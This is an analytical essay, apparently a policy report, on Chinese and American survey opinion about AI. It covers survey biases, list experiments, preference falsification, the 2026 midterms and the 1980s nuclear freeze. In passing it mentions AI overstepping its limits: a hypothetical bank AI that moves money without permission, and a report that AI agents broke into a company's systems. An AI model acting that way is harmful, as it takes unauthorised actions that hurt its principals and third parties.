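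Gallup defined AI by common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and named tools that people in each country know. This makes the question easier to understand but also reminds people of convenient products just before they say whether AI will improve daily life. People thinking of a homework helper are unlikely to consider a system that escapes control. The named tools also differ between countries, so Chinese and American respondents may be judging different products. Gallup held no test interviews in China, and Lau and Nugroho say they will watch whether the definition works equally well across countries.

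Gallup also tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, and many refused to choose. One South African proudly called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his company, but he also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup ended up asking a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion, which is a better way to find people who are both enthusiastic and afraid, provided respondents don't say yes out of habit.

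Some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, perhaps to be polite or to finish sooner. If this agreement bias were more common in China, it would raise Chinese agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed with two nearly opposite statements, that AI products make them excited and that AI products make them nervous. The answers to these limit how strong the bias can be.

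Suppose a share a of respondents agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely. If t is the share of sincere respondents who agree, the survey will find

a + (1 − a) × t

Only 40% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI makes them nervous, so at most 40% could be people who agree with any statement regardless of their views. Even at that maximum, the share of the remaining respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks would be (85 − 40) / 60 = 75%, almost twice the American figure. If only 20% agreed regardless of their views, it would be 81%.

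Correcting for agreement bias would make the Chinese look less worried. If a is 20%, the share who are sincerely nervous falls from 40% to 25%, and if Americans have no such bias, the gap in nervousness between the two countries grows from 24 points to 39. The bias could also account for many of the Chinese respondents who said they were both excited and nervous. So agreement bias can't explain Chinese optimism, but it weakens the evidence for a large worried minority.

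People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale. In Pew's table, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese were equally excited and concerned, compared with 38% of Americans. The South Koreans and Japanese may have more mixed feelings, or they may prefer middle answers. If Chinese respondents also prefer middle answers, GlobeScan's question could understate their concern relative to that of Americans, because it counts only people who called AI's dangers "very serious". A Chinese respondent might choose "somewhat" while an equally afraid American chooses "very". The Ipsos figures are less vulnerable to this problem because they count everyone who agrees, however strongly.

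Researchers can correct for such habits with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases that every respondent rates on the same scale they use for their own view. Suppose both of these people read about a bank whose AI moved money without permission until staff stopped it an hour later. He rates that danger "not very serious", which is lower than his "somewhat serious" for AI in general. She rates both "very serious". Relative to the same case, he is more worried about AI than she is.

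In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that mattered to them. In the raw answers, the Chinese claimed more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive elections. The order reversed when the researchers compared each person's answer with how much say that person thought imaginary citizens had.

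The method works only if people in both countries understand the story in the same way and judge it by the same standard they apply to themselves. A story about a bank might be a poor choice if Chinese respondents assume that the state will repay the money. Still, two or three vignettes would add a few minutes to the interview, and they might show whether young Chinese people see less danger in AI or only describe it in milder words.

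## Whether Chinese respondents say what they think

Corrections for coverage and response habits assume that respondents are trying to report their opinions, but some people in China may answer in ways that keep them out of trouble. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's views because the true ones seem risky or unwelcome. He used it to explain why Soviet rule collapsed so suddenly. If many citizens praise a government in public but dislike it in private, they don't know how many others feel the same way, and support that looks solid can vanish once a few people speak up.

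### Hidden, shaped and missing opinions

Suppose three people in Chongqing all tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. The first is a translator who thinks AI is ruining her profession but doesn't want to be on record disagreeing with something the government promotes. The second is a courier who means what he says, though he might be less sure if censors hadn't removed posts about driverless car crashes. The third is a retired welder who has never thought about AI and picks the answer that sounds right.

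Only the translator is falsifying her preference, and only her answer makes the poll wrong about what people believe. The courier accurately reports a belief that censorship helped to form. The welder has no settled belief for the poll to get right or wrong. An article in China Leadership Monitor raises the concern that some Chinese citizens treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, as the welder does.

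The translator might speak frankly if enough of her colleagues did so first. The courier might change his mind if he saw the missing posts, and the welder might change his answer if the pollster reworded the question.

The effect of censorship on beliefs depends partly on whether people look for what it hides. In one experiment, economists gave university students in Beijing free access to blocked foreign websites. Access alone had little effect, because the students mostly didn't use it to read political news. Students who were also encouraged for a time to read foreign news kept reading it afterward, and their opinions changed. So some sincere opinions in China would be different if people had read more foreign news, but lifting the block alone might not change them.

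Censorship probably affects opinions about AI products less than it affects opinions about catastrophe. A courier can judge a map app by using it, but his beliefs about a system that has escaped human control depend entirely on what he reads and hears.

Little is known about how Chinese censors treat discussion of losing control of AI. They sometimes suppress bad news about AI, such as posts about crashes. But Xi himself has warned that AI must not spiral out of control, and in 2023 a Beijing research organization published survey respondents' fears for human existence. Nobody seems to have measured whether censors remove posts about loss of control more often than other posts about AI.

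### Counting opinions that people won't admit to

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing it. Suppose a pollster shows 1,000 people four harmless statements, such as "I cook most evenings" and "I would like to live by the sea", and asks how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 2.1. Another 1,000 people see the same four statements plus a fifth, "AI has more benefits than drawbacks", and their average is 2.7.

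Because the pollster assigned people to the groups at random, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements. The extra 0.6 must then come from the fifth statement:

2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6, so about 60% agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks

If 85% agree when the pollster asks directly, the direct answers overstate agreement by 25 points.

The translator can leave the fifth statement out of her count without anyone knowing. The method protects her only if she agrees with at least one of the other statements, since an answer of zero would reveal that she doesn't agree with the one about AI. Researchers therefore choose a set of harmless statements that few people would accept or reject in full. They also prefer statements that nobody can check, such as "I consider myself a sports fan" rather than "I attend a match once a week".

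This protection makes the estimate much less precise. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) calculate that a typical list experiment with 2,000 respondents has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The 95% margin of error is therefore about eight points instead of two. In the example above, the true overstatement could be from about 17 to 33 points. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

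### What Chinese list experiments found

No list experiment on Chinese opinion about AI appears to have been published. The existing list experiments in China are about the government, and their estimates of overstatement range from 4 to about 35 points.

The political scientist Wenfang Tang put a list experiment into a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 and found almost no falsification. Later studies with online samples found more. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 internet users in the spring of 2018, just after China removed the limit on presidential terms. Respondents said how many groups on a list they trusted. The list included neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. For some respondents it also included the central government, and for others, local government. A separate experiment used a list of practices such as bike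 sharing and smoking to measure support for removing the term limit.

Nicholson and Huang also report the results of two earlier online experiments. In one, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found that the share of people who lacked confidence in the central government was 25 points higher than direct answers showed. In the other, Xiaojun Li, Weiyi Shi and Boliang Zhu found a 28-point difference on trust in national leaders.

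A team at the University of Southern California (USC) ran two more online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people. It used quotas to match each sample to the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province, which the earlier online surveys had not done. The team asked about support for Xi and the system of government directly, and then again using lists.

| Study and attitude | Direct answer | List estimate | Difference (points) |
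|---|---|---|---|
| Tang: trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang: trusts local government | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| Nicholson and Huang: trusts the central government | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang: supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| USC team: supports Xi's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
| USC team: thinks China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

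The USC team puts the average overstatement at 28.5 points in one part of its article and 25.5 in another. "25 to 30 points" is a fair summary of the high estimates.

Some of the spread comes from differences between the questions. People in China often complain about local government, while the removal of the term limit was a recent decision that kept Xi in power. Respondents are probably more careful when asked about the term limit.

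The way the researchers ran the surveys also matters. The USC team notes that respondents in face-to-face surveys sometimes count list items on their fingers, which can show the interviewer which items they agree with. Some of the list statements in Tang's survey were also easy to check. These flaws could have hidden some falsification in his survey, but people may instead have grown more cautious after 2013. Nicholson and Huang mention both the change of method and the passage of time.

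Chance may explain much of the rest. The list estimate for trust in local government is 67%, but its 95% interval extends below 50%, a margin of at least 17 points. When estimates are that imprecise, finding 14 points in one study and 25 in another is weak evidence that the populations really differ.

Results from other authoritarian countries suggest that the highest Chinese estimates are unusual. Blair and colleagues combined 21 list experiments and found that people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average. They expect the true overstatement to lie between 4 and 24 points in about half of such cases. Either Chinese citizens hide their opinions more than most people under authoritarian rule, or the newer experiments exaggerate the difference.

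### When the list itself lowers the estimate

People may undercount when a list gets longer, even if it contains nothing sensitive. Researchers call this artificial deflation, and it looks the same as preference falsification. They can detect it with a placebo, a list whose extra item nobody has reason to lie about.

In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) tried this in Russia. Their list estimates of Vladimir Putin's support in 2020–21 were 9 to 23 points lower than his support in direct answers. They also asked about Fidel Castro, the dead leader of Cuba, whom Russians can presumably criticize without fear. In March 2021, 56% said they supported Castro when asked directly, but the list estimate was 34%. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the list estimate was also 22 points lower, at 39% compared with 61%. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin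 was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they could not rule out some falsification.

A 22-point drop for Castro is nearly as large as the drops the USC team found for Xi. The gap for Castro also grew from 14 points to 31 when Frye and colleagues, in 2022, replaced the lists of politicians with lists of statements about the respondents themselves, a format closer to the USC team's. The main texts of the USC article and of Nicholson and Huang don't describe a placebo list, so deflation could account for much of the difference in either study.

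Trust in local government partly serves as a placebo. Reported trust fell by only five points, although Nicholson and Huang used the same list and any respondent could see any version. This is some evidence that their lists did not artificially lower answers by 20 points, but the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

Deflation lowers estimates, so it can't explain one of the USC team's results, which rose by about 30 points. When asked directly, only 8% of the people who would not protest said that fear was the reason, but in the list experiment nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Some of the rise could come from the format, because the direct question made people choose between fear of the consequences and support for the government's policies. A person who felt both could choose support there and still count the statement about fear on a list. Longer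 lists can also raise estimates among some people, as Ostwald and Riambau (2019) found among less educated respondents in Singapore in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*. Even so, a rise this large suggests that some Chinese respondents conceal fear.

### A purge in Shanghai, and people who don't answer

Two other studies looked for falsification without using lists. Jiang and Yang (2015), in *Lying or Believing?*, used a national survey that happened to be under way in September 2006, when the central government dismissed Chen Liangyu, Shanghai's popular Party chief, for corruption. The survey included 119 people in Shanghai interviewed before the announcement and another 281 interviewed there afterward.

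The survey asked openly political questions, such as whether following the government can ever be wrong. It also asked questions that seemed less political, such as how happy people were and whether courts always side with the government. If Shanghai residents believed that Chen was corrupt, his fall should have made them more supportive on the political questions without making them less happy or more cynical about the courts.

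Compared with changes elsewhere in China, expressed support in Shanghai rose by about 35% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The researchers' index of actual support, built from the less political questions, fell by 50% to 60% of a standard deviation. After the purge, residents also gave more loyal answers to older interviewers, whom they may have mistaken for officials. That makes it harder to explain the results as sincere support for Beijing mixed with sadness about Chen.

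The study shows that falsification can rise quickly under political pressure, but its units can't be converted into percentage points for the Ipsos survey. Happiness is also an indirect measure of support for a government. Chinese media condemned Chen in unison, yet many people in Shanghai seem not to have believed this propaganda, perhaps because they knew his record as mayor. Official enthusiasm for AI may likewise persuade people less where they can judge the results for themselves.

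*In Search of Self-Censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) measures how much more often people said "don't know" or gave no answer to questions about confidence in government, democracy and human rights than to less sensitive questions, such as those about satisfaction with life. The difference averaged 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in democracies. In most authoritarian countries it was no higher than in a typical democracy, but China's was among the highest in its 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys.

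A low refusal rate doesn't prove that people are honest. The index misses people who lie, because they still give an answer. Refusals could also be rare because few people dislike their government, so few have anything to hide, even when criticism is dangerous.

The two studies differ on who hides opinions. Shen and Truex found that older, rural and less educated people refused to answer most often, while young Chinese refused about as rarely as people in Western democracies. Jiang and Yang found that in Shanghai, the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users and state employees falsified their opinions most. Nicholson and Huang likewise found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in government and people with low incomes did not. Perhaps people with little schooling stay silent when a question worries them, while people with more to lose give the expected answer.

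The better-off people the Ipsos survey reaches in China may be the least likely to refuse a question and the most likely to answer it insincerely.

### Is AI a sensitive subject?

All of this evidence is about opinions of the government. A respondent might lie about Xi and tell the truth about chatbots. Blair and colleagues argue that sensitivity distorts an answer only when four conditions hold:

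- The respondent has somebody in mind who might judge the answer, such as the state, an interviewer or a neighbor.
- She thinks that this person or organization could learn what she said.
- She thinks she knows which answer they prefer.
- She expects some cost, from embarrassment to prison, if she gives a different one.

For the Ipsos question, the first three conditions could easily hold in China. Respondents may assume that officials can read an online survey, and officials are openly enthusiastic about AI. The last condition is doubtful, because ordinary respondents seem unlikely to expect punishment for saying that AI products have more drawbacks than benefits.

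Chinese people do complain about AI. Taxi drivers have objected openly to robotaxis, and many workers tell pollsters that they expect AI to replace them. The Beijing students put surveillance first among the dangers of AI, even though they had to give a WeChat ID to take part. They didn't have to say whose surveillance they meant, which made the answer less daring, but frightened respondents would probably have chosen something safer.

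Complaining about a consequence of AI is also different from opposing the government's policy on it. In a list experiment in Beijing, Dai (2014) found that people censored themselves most on fundamental political issues and were more candid about economic ones. The Ipsos question about products resembles an economic question. Asking whether Beijing should halt the development of advanced AI would be closer to the question about term limits, since a "yes" would challenge a national strategy. Chinese respondents may therefore be least frank in the surveys that matter most for restraint in AI development.

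Some evidence suggests that fear of the state affects survey answers less than outsiders assume. Shen and Truex mention experiments in which naming the Communist Party as the survey's sponsor did not make answers more politically correct. Respondents may not mind the Party knowing their views, or they may have assumed all along that it could find out.

People can also misreport their views for social reasons, without any official being involved. Nicholson and Huang measured how much respondents adjust their behavior to impress others, and found that those who do it more were more likely to overstate their trust in the central government. Answers about AI could be distorted in a similar way. A middle manager in Shenzhen who dislikes AI might praise it because she doesn't want to seem old-fashioned, especially if everyone around her is taking courses in it.

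An overstatement of 25 to 30 points seems too large for a question about products. The 5 points for local government and the 14-point average for authoritarian governments are more plausible guides, though neither measures opinion on AI. A list experiment with a placebo could give a better estimate, but it would need more than 2,000 respondents, because at that size list experiments often fail to detect an overstatement of 10 points. An easier check would be to compare how often Chinese respondents say "don't know" to questions about AI and to questions about another product, such as electric bicycles.

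### How far falsification could shrink the gap

Chinese and American respondents differ by 47 points on the Ipsos question about benefits and drawbacks. The table shows how much of that gap would remain if Chinese respondents overstated their optimism by various amounts and Americans answered honestly.

| Assumed overstatement in China | Chinese share seeing more benefits | Gap with the US (38%) |
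|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 47 points |
| 5 points, as for trust in local government | 80% | 42 points |
| 14 points, the average for authoritarian governments | 71% | 33 points |
| 25 points | 60% | 22 points |
| 30 points | 55% | 17 points |

The Chinese public is still clearly more positive than the American public under the largest assumption about falsification. Falsification would have to reach 47 points to close the gap, about 12 points more than the largest difference the USC team found on any question about support for the government.

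Falsification could also combine with poor coverage. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the kind of people Ipsos reaches make up 60% of Chinese adults, and that 40% of everyone else is positive. If the people Ipsos reaches overstate their optimism by 25 points, the national figure is

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52%

The gap is then 14 points, or 11 if the overstatement is 30 points. It would disappear if nobody outside the group were positive about AI and those inside it overstated their optimism by 22 points, since 0.6 × 63 is about 38. But no survey suggests that almost nobody in the other 40% of Chinese adults likes AI.

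So the Chinese lead in optimism is probably real, although its size is uncertain. It is less certain that Chinese people worry less than Americans. The Ipsos gap in nervousness about AI products is only 24 points, and it would disappear if Chinese respondents hid their nervousness as much as the highest estimates suggest they hide disapproval of the government. A more moderate assumption is eight points, the average amount by which Blair and colleagues found that people underreport opposition to authoritarian governments. That would raise Chinese nervousness from 40% to 48% and leave a gap of 16 points. Agreement bias would have the opposite effect.

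The same adjustment doesn't work for questions about catastrophe. There is no national Chinese figure to adjust, only the 17% of Beijing students who saw a threat to humanity. It is also unclear whether that figure should be raised or lowered. A student who thinks of AI as a national project might hide her fear of it, while one who has heard that Xi wants AI kept under control might decide that concern is the responsible answer. The 25-point adjustment comes from questions about confidence in the central government, and there is no evidence that people hide fear of extinction in the same way. Adding it to the students' figure anyway would give 42%, almost the same as YouGov's 44% for Americans.

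Many people may also have no opinion on the subject to hide. Blair and colleagues' calculation assumes that each respondent has a true view, but the welder in Chongqing has none. A list experiment would still produce an estimate for people like him, and would count the courier as sincere even if he had never come across an argument that AI might escape control.

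## Whether American opinion limits or frees American leaders

Americans risk little by telling a pollster that they dislike AI, so their answers are easier to take at face value than Chinese ones. It is less clear that the answers matter in Washington. The argument that public worry frees American leaders to hold AI back needs five claims to be true:

1. Most Americans are worried about AI.
2. Worried voters would accept slower AI development.
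3. They would accept it even if China might not slow down.
4. They care enough about it to reward or punish leaders.
5. Leaders respond.

The argument fails if any of these five claims is false. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Worry, and what people would give up

The easiest claim to support is that Americans worry about AI. This worry was already common in the summer, and it lasted until the November midterm elections for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* cites an NBC exit poll in which two thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than it will help. A month earlier, half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings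 Turn More Negative* (2026).

Much of this worry has nothing to do with AI escaping human control. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans are extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year before. Eriech Tapia, a 30-year-old Republican in Virginia, told them he thinks data centers help the United States compete with other nations but worries about their electricity use. It is hard to tell from this whether he would welcome a limit on training the most powerful models.

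A president who wanted to slow AI down might not care whether voters agreed with him because they were worried about their jobs, their electricity bills or human survival. But voters with different worries would support different policies. Those worried about their jobs might prefer payments for laid-off workers, and those worried about their bills might prefer a rule that makes technology companies pay for their own power plants. Either policy could leave the development of dangerous systems untouched.

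Support for slower AI development is very high when pollsters ask about safety. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). That is more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival, so the standards must also have the support of many people who don't share that concern.

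The weakness of this result is that someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would hardly mind slower development. Real restraint would probably hurt people in other ways, perhaps through canceled construction projects or smaller retirement accounts. Voters care far more about the economy than about AI, so if a president slowed AI and a recession followed, they would judge him on the recession, whether or not he had caused it.

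Only 24% of Americans told Ipsos that AI would improve the economy. Pew Research Center found that just 21% were very concerned about the stock market, compared with 73% about the price of food and consumer goods. Voters might not miss economic gains they never expected, so they could plausibly accept slower AI progress as long as the costs fell mainly on investors. They would be much less likely to accept it if it hurt their wages.

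### Slowing down while China may not

Polls on pausing AI and on racing China leave the third claim in doubt. Most Americans support a pause, but more than three quarters think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead in AI. Opinion could also change once opponents of a limit started talking about China, and voters' reaction would then depend partly on who had proposed the limit.

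A voter who can't judge a limit on its merits can still judge the politician behind it. Say she thinks there is an even chance that limiting AI alongside China is in America's interest. She expects a dove, a leader known for favoring conciliation, to propose it every time it is a good idea and 80% of the time when it is a bad one. She expects a hawk, known for toughness toward rivals, to propose it half the time when it is good and only 5% of the time when it is bad. The chance that the limit is a good idea, given who proposed it, is then

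Dove: (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%

Hawk: (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 91%

She learns almost nothing from the dove's proposal, because he would probably have made it anyway, but the hawk's proposal persuades her because it goes against his reputation.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to test whether voters think this way. Respondents read about an American president, described as either a hawk or a dove, who either did or didn't make a conciliatory move toward a rival. Conciliation did less political damage to hawks than to doves. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage even when the rival did not respond well and the effort failed.

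If this carries over to AI, President Trump could accept a limit with less political risk than a Democrat could. He has promised American dominance in AI, so few people would suspect him of slowing down because he is soft on China. His voters would also need the most persuading, since Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI.

The experiments were about conciliation between countries, though, and a limit that the United States adopted alone would differ because no other country would have made a concession in return. Democrats could accuse Trump of giving away the lead. A hawk's advantage also makes restraint less politically risky for him but doesn't give him a reason to want it.

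### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

The fourth claim is about salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they judge leaders or vote. Pollsters measured it in several ways before the midterms of November 3. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters to rate 16 issues one by one, and AI ranked 11th. An AP-NORC poll reported by EconoTimes asked adults whether each issue was among the most important to their vote. Gallup asked registered voters how important data center construction was to them, and UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* gives the comparable figure for the economy. Gallup's separate monthly survey, *Most Important Problem*, lets people name any problem instead of choosing from a list.

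| Question | AI | Economy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important to their vote | 44% | 84% | Pew Research Center |
| Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | 85% | EconoTimes |
| Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data centers) | 50% | EconoTimes, UA.News |
| Most important problem facing the country | 1% (computers and technology) | 31% (all economic problems) | Gallup |

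AI ranks lower the more a poll makes it compete with other issues. People who rate issues separately can call a dozen of them very important, but when asked to name a problem themselves, hardly anyone mentions AI. In September, 1% mentioned technology, a share no higher than in April, before AI agents broke into another company's systems.

A survey taken after the vote supports this. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, says AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote." If AI decided 1% of votes and three quarters of those went to one party, it would have changed the margin between the parties by half a point. Democrats led by eight points in Pew's October poll.

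Other evidence makes AI look much more important to voters. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers.

These results are compatible with Buchanan's 1%. A voter choosing a senator weighs data centers against food prices, the war with Iran and Trump, so data centers can be a major factor without being the deciding one. On a local ballot measure, she votes on data centers alone. The low salience of AI therefore protects politicians from public opinion only when voters are weighing AI against other issues.

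But a vote against a data center is weak evidence of support for restraint in AI development. Earlier CBS News polling found that opposition came from concerns about the environment and local resources. The company can often build in another county, and development slows only if enough places refuse. Local and general worry are somewhat connected, since voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centers most, but a voter could still oppose a data center nearby and be happy to see it built in another state.

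### What the midterms can show

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Opposition to data centers helped shape key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) lists Democrats who campaigned against data centers and won, including Sherrod Brown, elected senator in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake."

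A list of winners can't show that the issue won them their seats, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, even in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points. To isolate the effect of AI, someone would have to compare Democrats who campaigned against data centers with similar Democrats who did not, and check whether the first group did better than Democrats usually do in their states.

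Exit polls offer a simpler explanation for the result. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and reports that most voters disapproved of his tariffs, his immigration enforcement and the decision to attack Iran. In a survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to him (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). His approval before the election was 30%, the lowest of his second term (Pew Research Center, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026).

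Voters who wanted to punish someone over AI may not have known whom to punish. In April, 51% told Fox News (2026) that Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. By October, views of the issue's importance had become somewhat more partisan, with 54% of voters backing Democrats calling AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Even so, Republicans disliked leaders who supported local data centers by 44% to 14%.

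Campaign spending is another test, because both sides of the regulation debate had money to spend through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Public First, which is partly funded by the AI company Anthropic, favors stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation.

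According to NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress (59%) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (85%) won, with two races not yet called. These win rates don't show which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help.

Competitive races are more informative. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 such races that had been called by the morning after the election. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of them. But her count combines the two industries, with crypto's largest super PAC alone spending $166 million, and many of the losers were Republicans in a year that favored Democrats.

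The clearest fight over AI policy took place in a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost even though Public First, which favored regulation, spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost among Democrats, who are more worried about AI than Republicans. The race may have been decided by something unrelated to AI, but the result does not support the idea that voters reward politicians who restrain AI.

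Leading the Future and Public First then spent little on the general election. The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to figures from The Intercept relayed by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* instead reports that Leading the Future considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. Both explanations could be true, but only Sledge's implies that public opinion frightened the industry.

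The midterms as a whole suggest that politicians who back a data center near people's homes can expect trouble. They offer little evidence that voters will reward or punish national leaders for how they handle the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Do leaders follow opinion or make it?

Leaders might respond to worry about AI even if it decides few votes, because they know an opponent could make it a major issue, particularly after a disaster. In 1961, the political scientist V. O. Key called this kind of dormant concern latent opinion, and he thought politicians paid close attention to it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, seems to make a similar point. According to NDTV Profit, he says members of Congress will fear being on the wrong side of voters more than the industry's money.

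*Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) provides the best experimental evidence that leaders respond to public opinion on national security. The paper distinguishes two ways opinion can affect policy. Leaders in office may adjust to what the public wants (responsiveness), or voters may choose leaders who already agree with them (selection).

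To test whether leaders respond to public opinion, researchers asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a hypothetical military crisis. They randomly assigned some members to read that the public favored using force and others to read that it was opposed. Those who read that the public was in favor were more willing to use force, and members expected that going against public opinion would do them serious political harm. Random assignment matters because in real crises, leaders and the public usually see the same events, so they could agree without either influencing the other.

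To test selection, the researchers asked Israelis and Americans to choose between made-up parties or candidates whose positions and personal traits varied at random. Security policy affected people's choices about as much as economic policy did, and far more than a candidate's race, gender or experience.

Selection may have played a role in 2026. The new members of the House include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the push for AI laws in California and Colorado. But participants in the Tomz experiment read the candidates' security policies, while few real voters know whether their representative wants to limit the training of AI models. The test of responsiveness has a similar limitation, since decisions about computing power usually don't get the daily news coverage that a decision to go to war does.

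Critics think leaders influence public opinion more than it influences them. In *Follow the Leader?*, Gabriel Lenz (2012) examined repeated surveys of the same people and found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's positions. In *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page (2005) compared the views of American officials over three decades with those of the public, business leaders, experts and labor unions. Officials' views followed those of business leaders most closely, then those of experts, while the public had little effect.

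Opinion on AI shows some signs of being shaped by elites. Fear of extinction from AI has grown among liberals but not among conservatives, whose president calls such warnings a hoax. But elites can't create whatever opinion they like. Trump praises data centers and often promotes AI, yet Republicans still dislike politicians who want to build data centers near them.

Leaders also have to know what the public thinks. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% put AI or data centers in the top three, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The staffers were about right on AI's ranking, but a member of Congress who relied on their answers would probably have missed how many people would vote against a data center if given the chance.

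A president answers mainly to his own coalition, and Trump can't run for a third term. Public opinion on AI may therefore matter less to him than the views of Republican voters, donors and members of Congress.

### The nuclear freeze of the early 1980s

Americans have demanded restraint before on a dangerous technology that a rival was also developing. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal grew into a mass movement, and in June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York.

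In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72% of Americans favored a nuclear freeze, and most polls over the next two years found similar support. That fall, freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them. But support was conditional. In the May poll, only a minority favored a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat ahead. Opinion on AI may be just as conditional if arguments about China affect voters the way arguments about the Soviet Union did.

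President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze, saying that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. Congress was divided:

| Date | Vote on a freeze resolution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1982 | House of Representatives | Rejected, 204 to 202 |
| May 1983 | House of Representatives | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| October 1983 | Senate | Set aside, 58 to 40 |

Democrats gained 26 seats in the midterms between the two House votes, too few to account for the 76 additional votes. Amendments had also weakened the resolution, making it easier to support, and it was not binding. Later the same month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped.

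Opposing the freeze did not keep Reagan from winning re-election in 1984. He won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Seven in ten voters wanted a freeze, so many of them must have voted for Reagan anyway, perhaps because the economy was recovering.

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*, Jeffrey Knopf (1998) argues that the movement nevertheless changed American policy. The Reagan administration was in no hurry to negotiate over long-range nuclear weapons when it took office. It proposed talks in May 1982, when the movement was near its peak, and Knopf concludes that public pressure was an important reason. He argues that protest can work in several ways, including by making a president worry about the next election and by strengthening members of Congress who already favor negotiation. In 1983, some moderates in Congress supported the MX missile only after the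 administration promised to be more flexible in arms talks.

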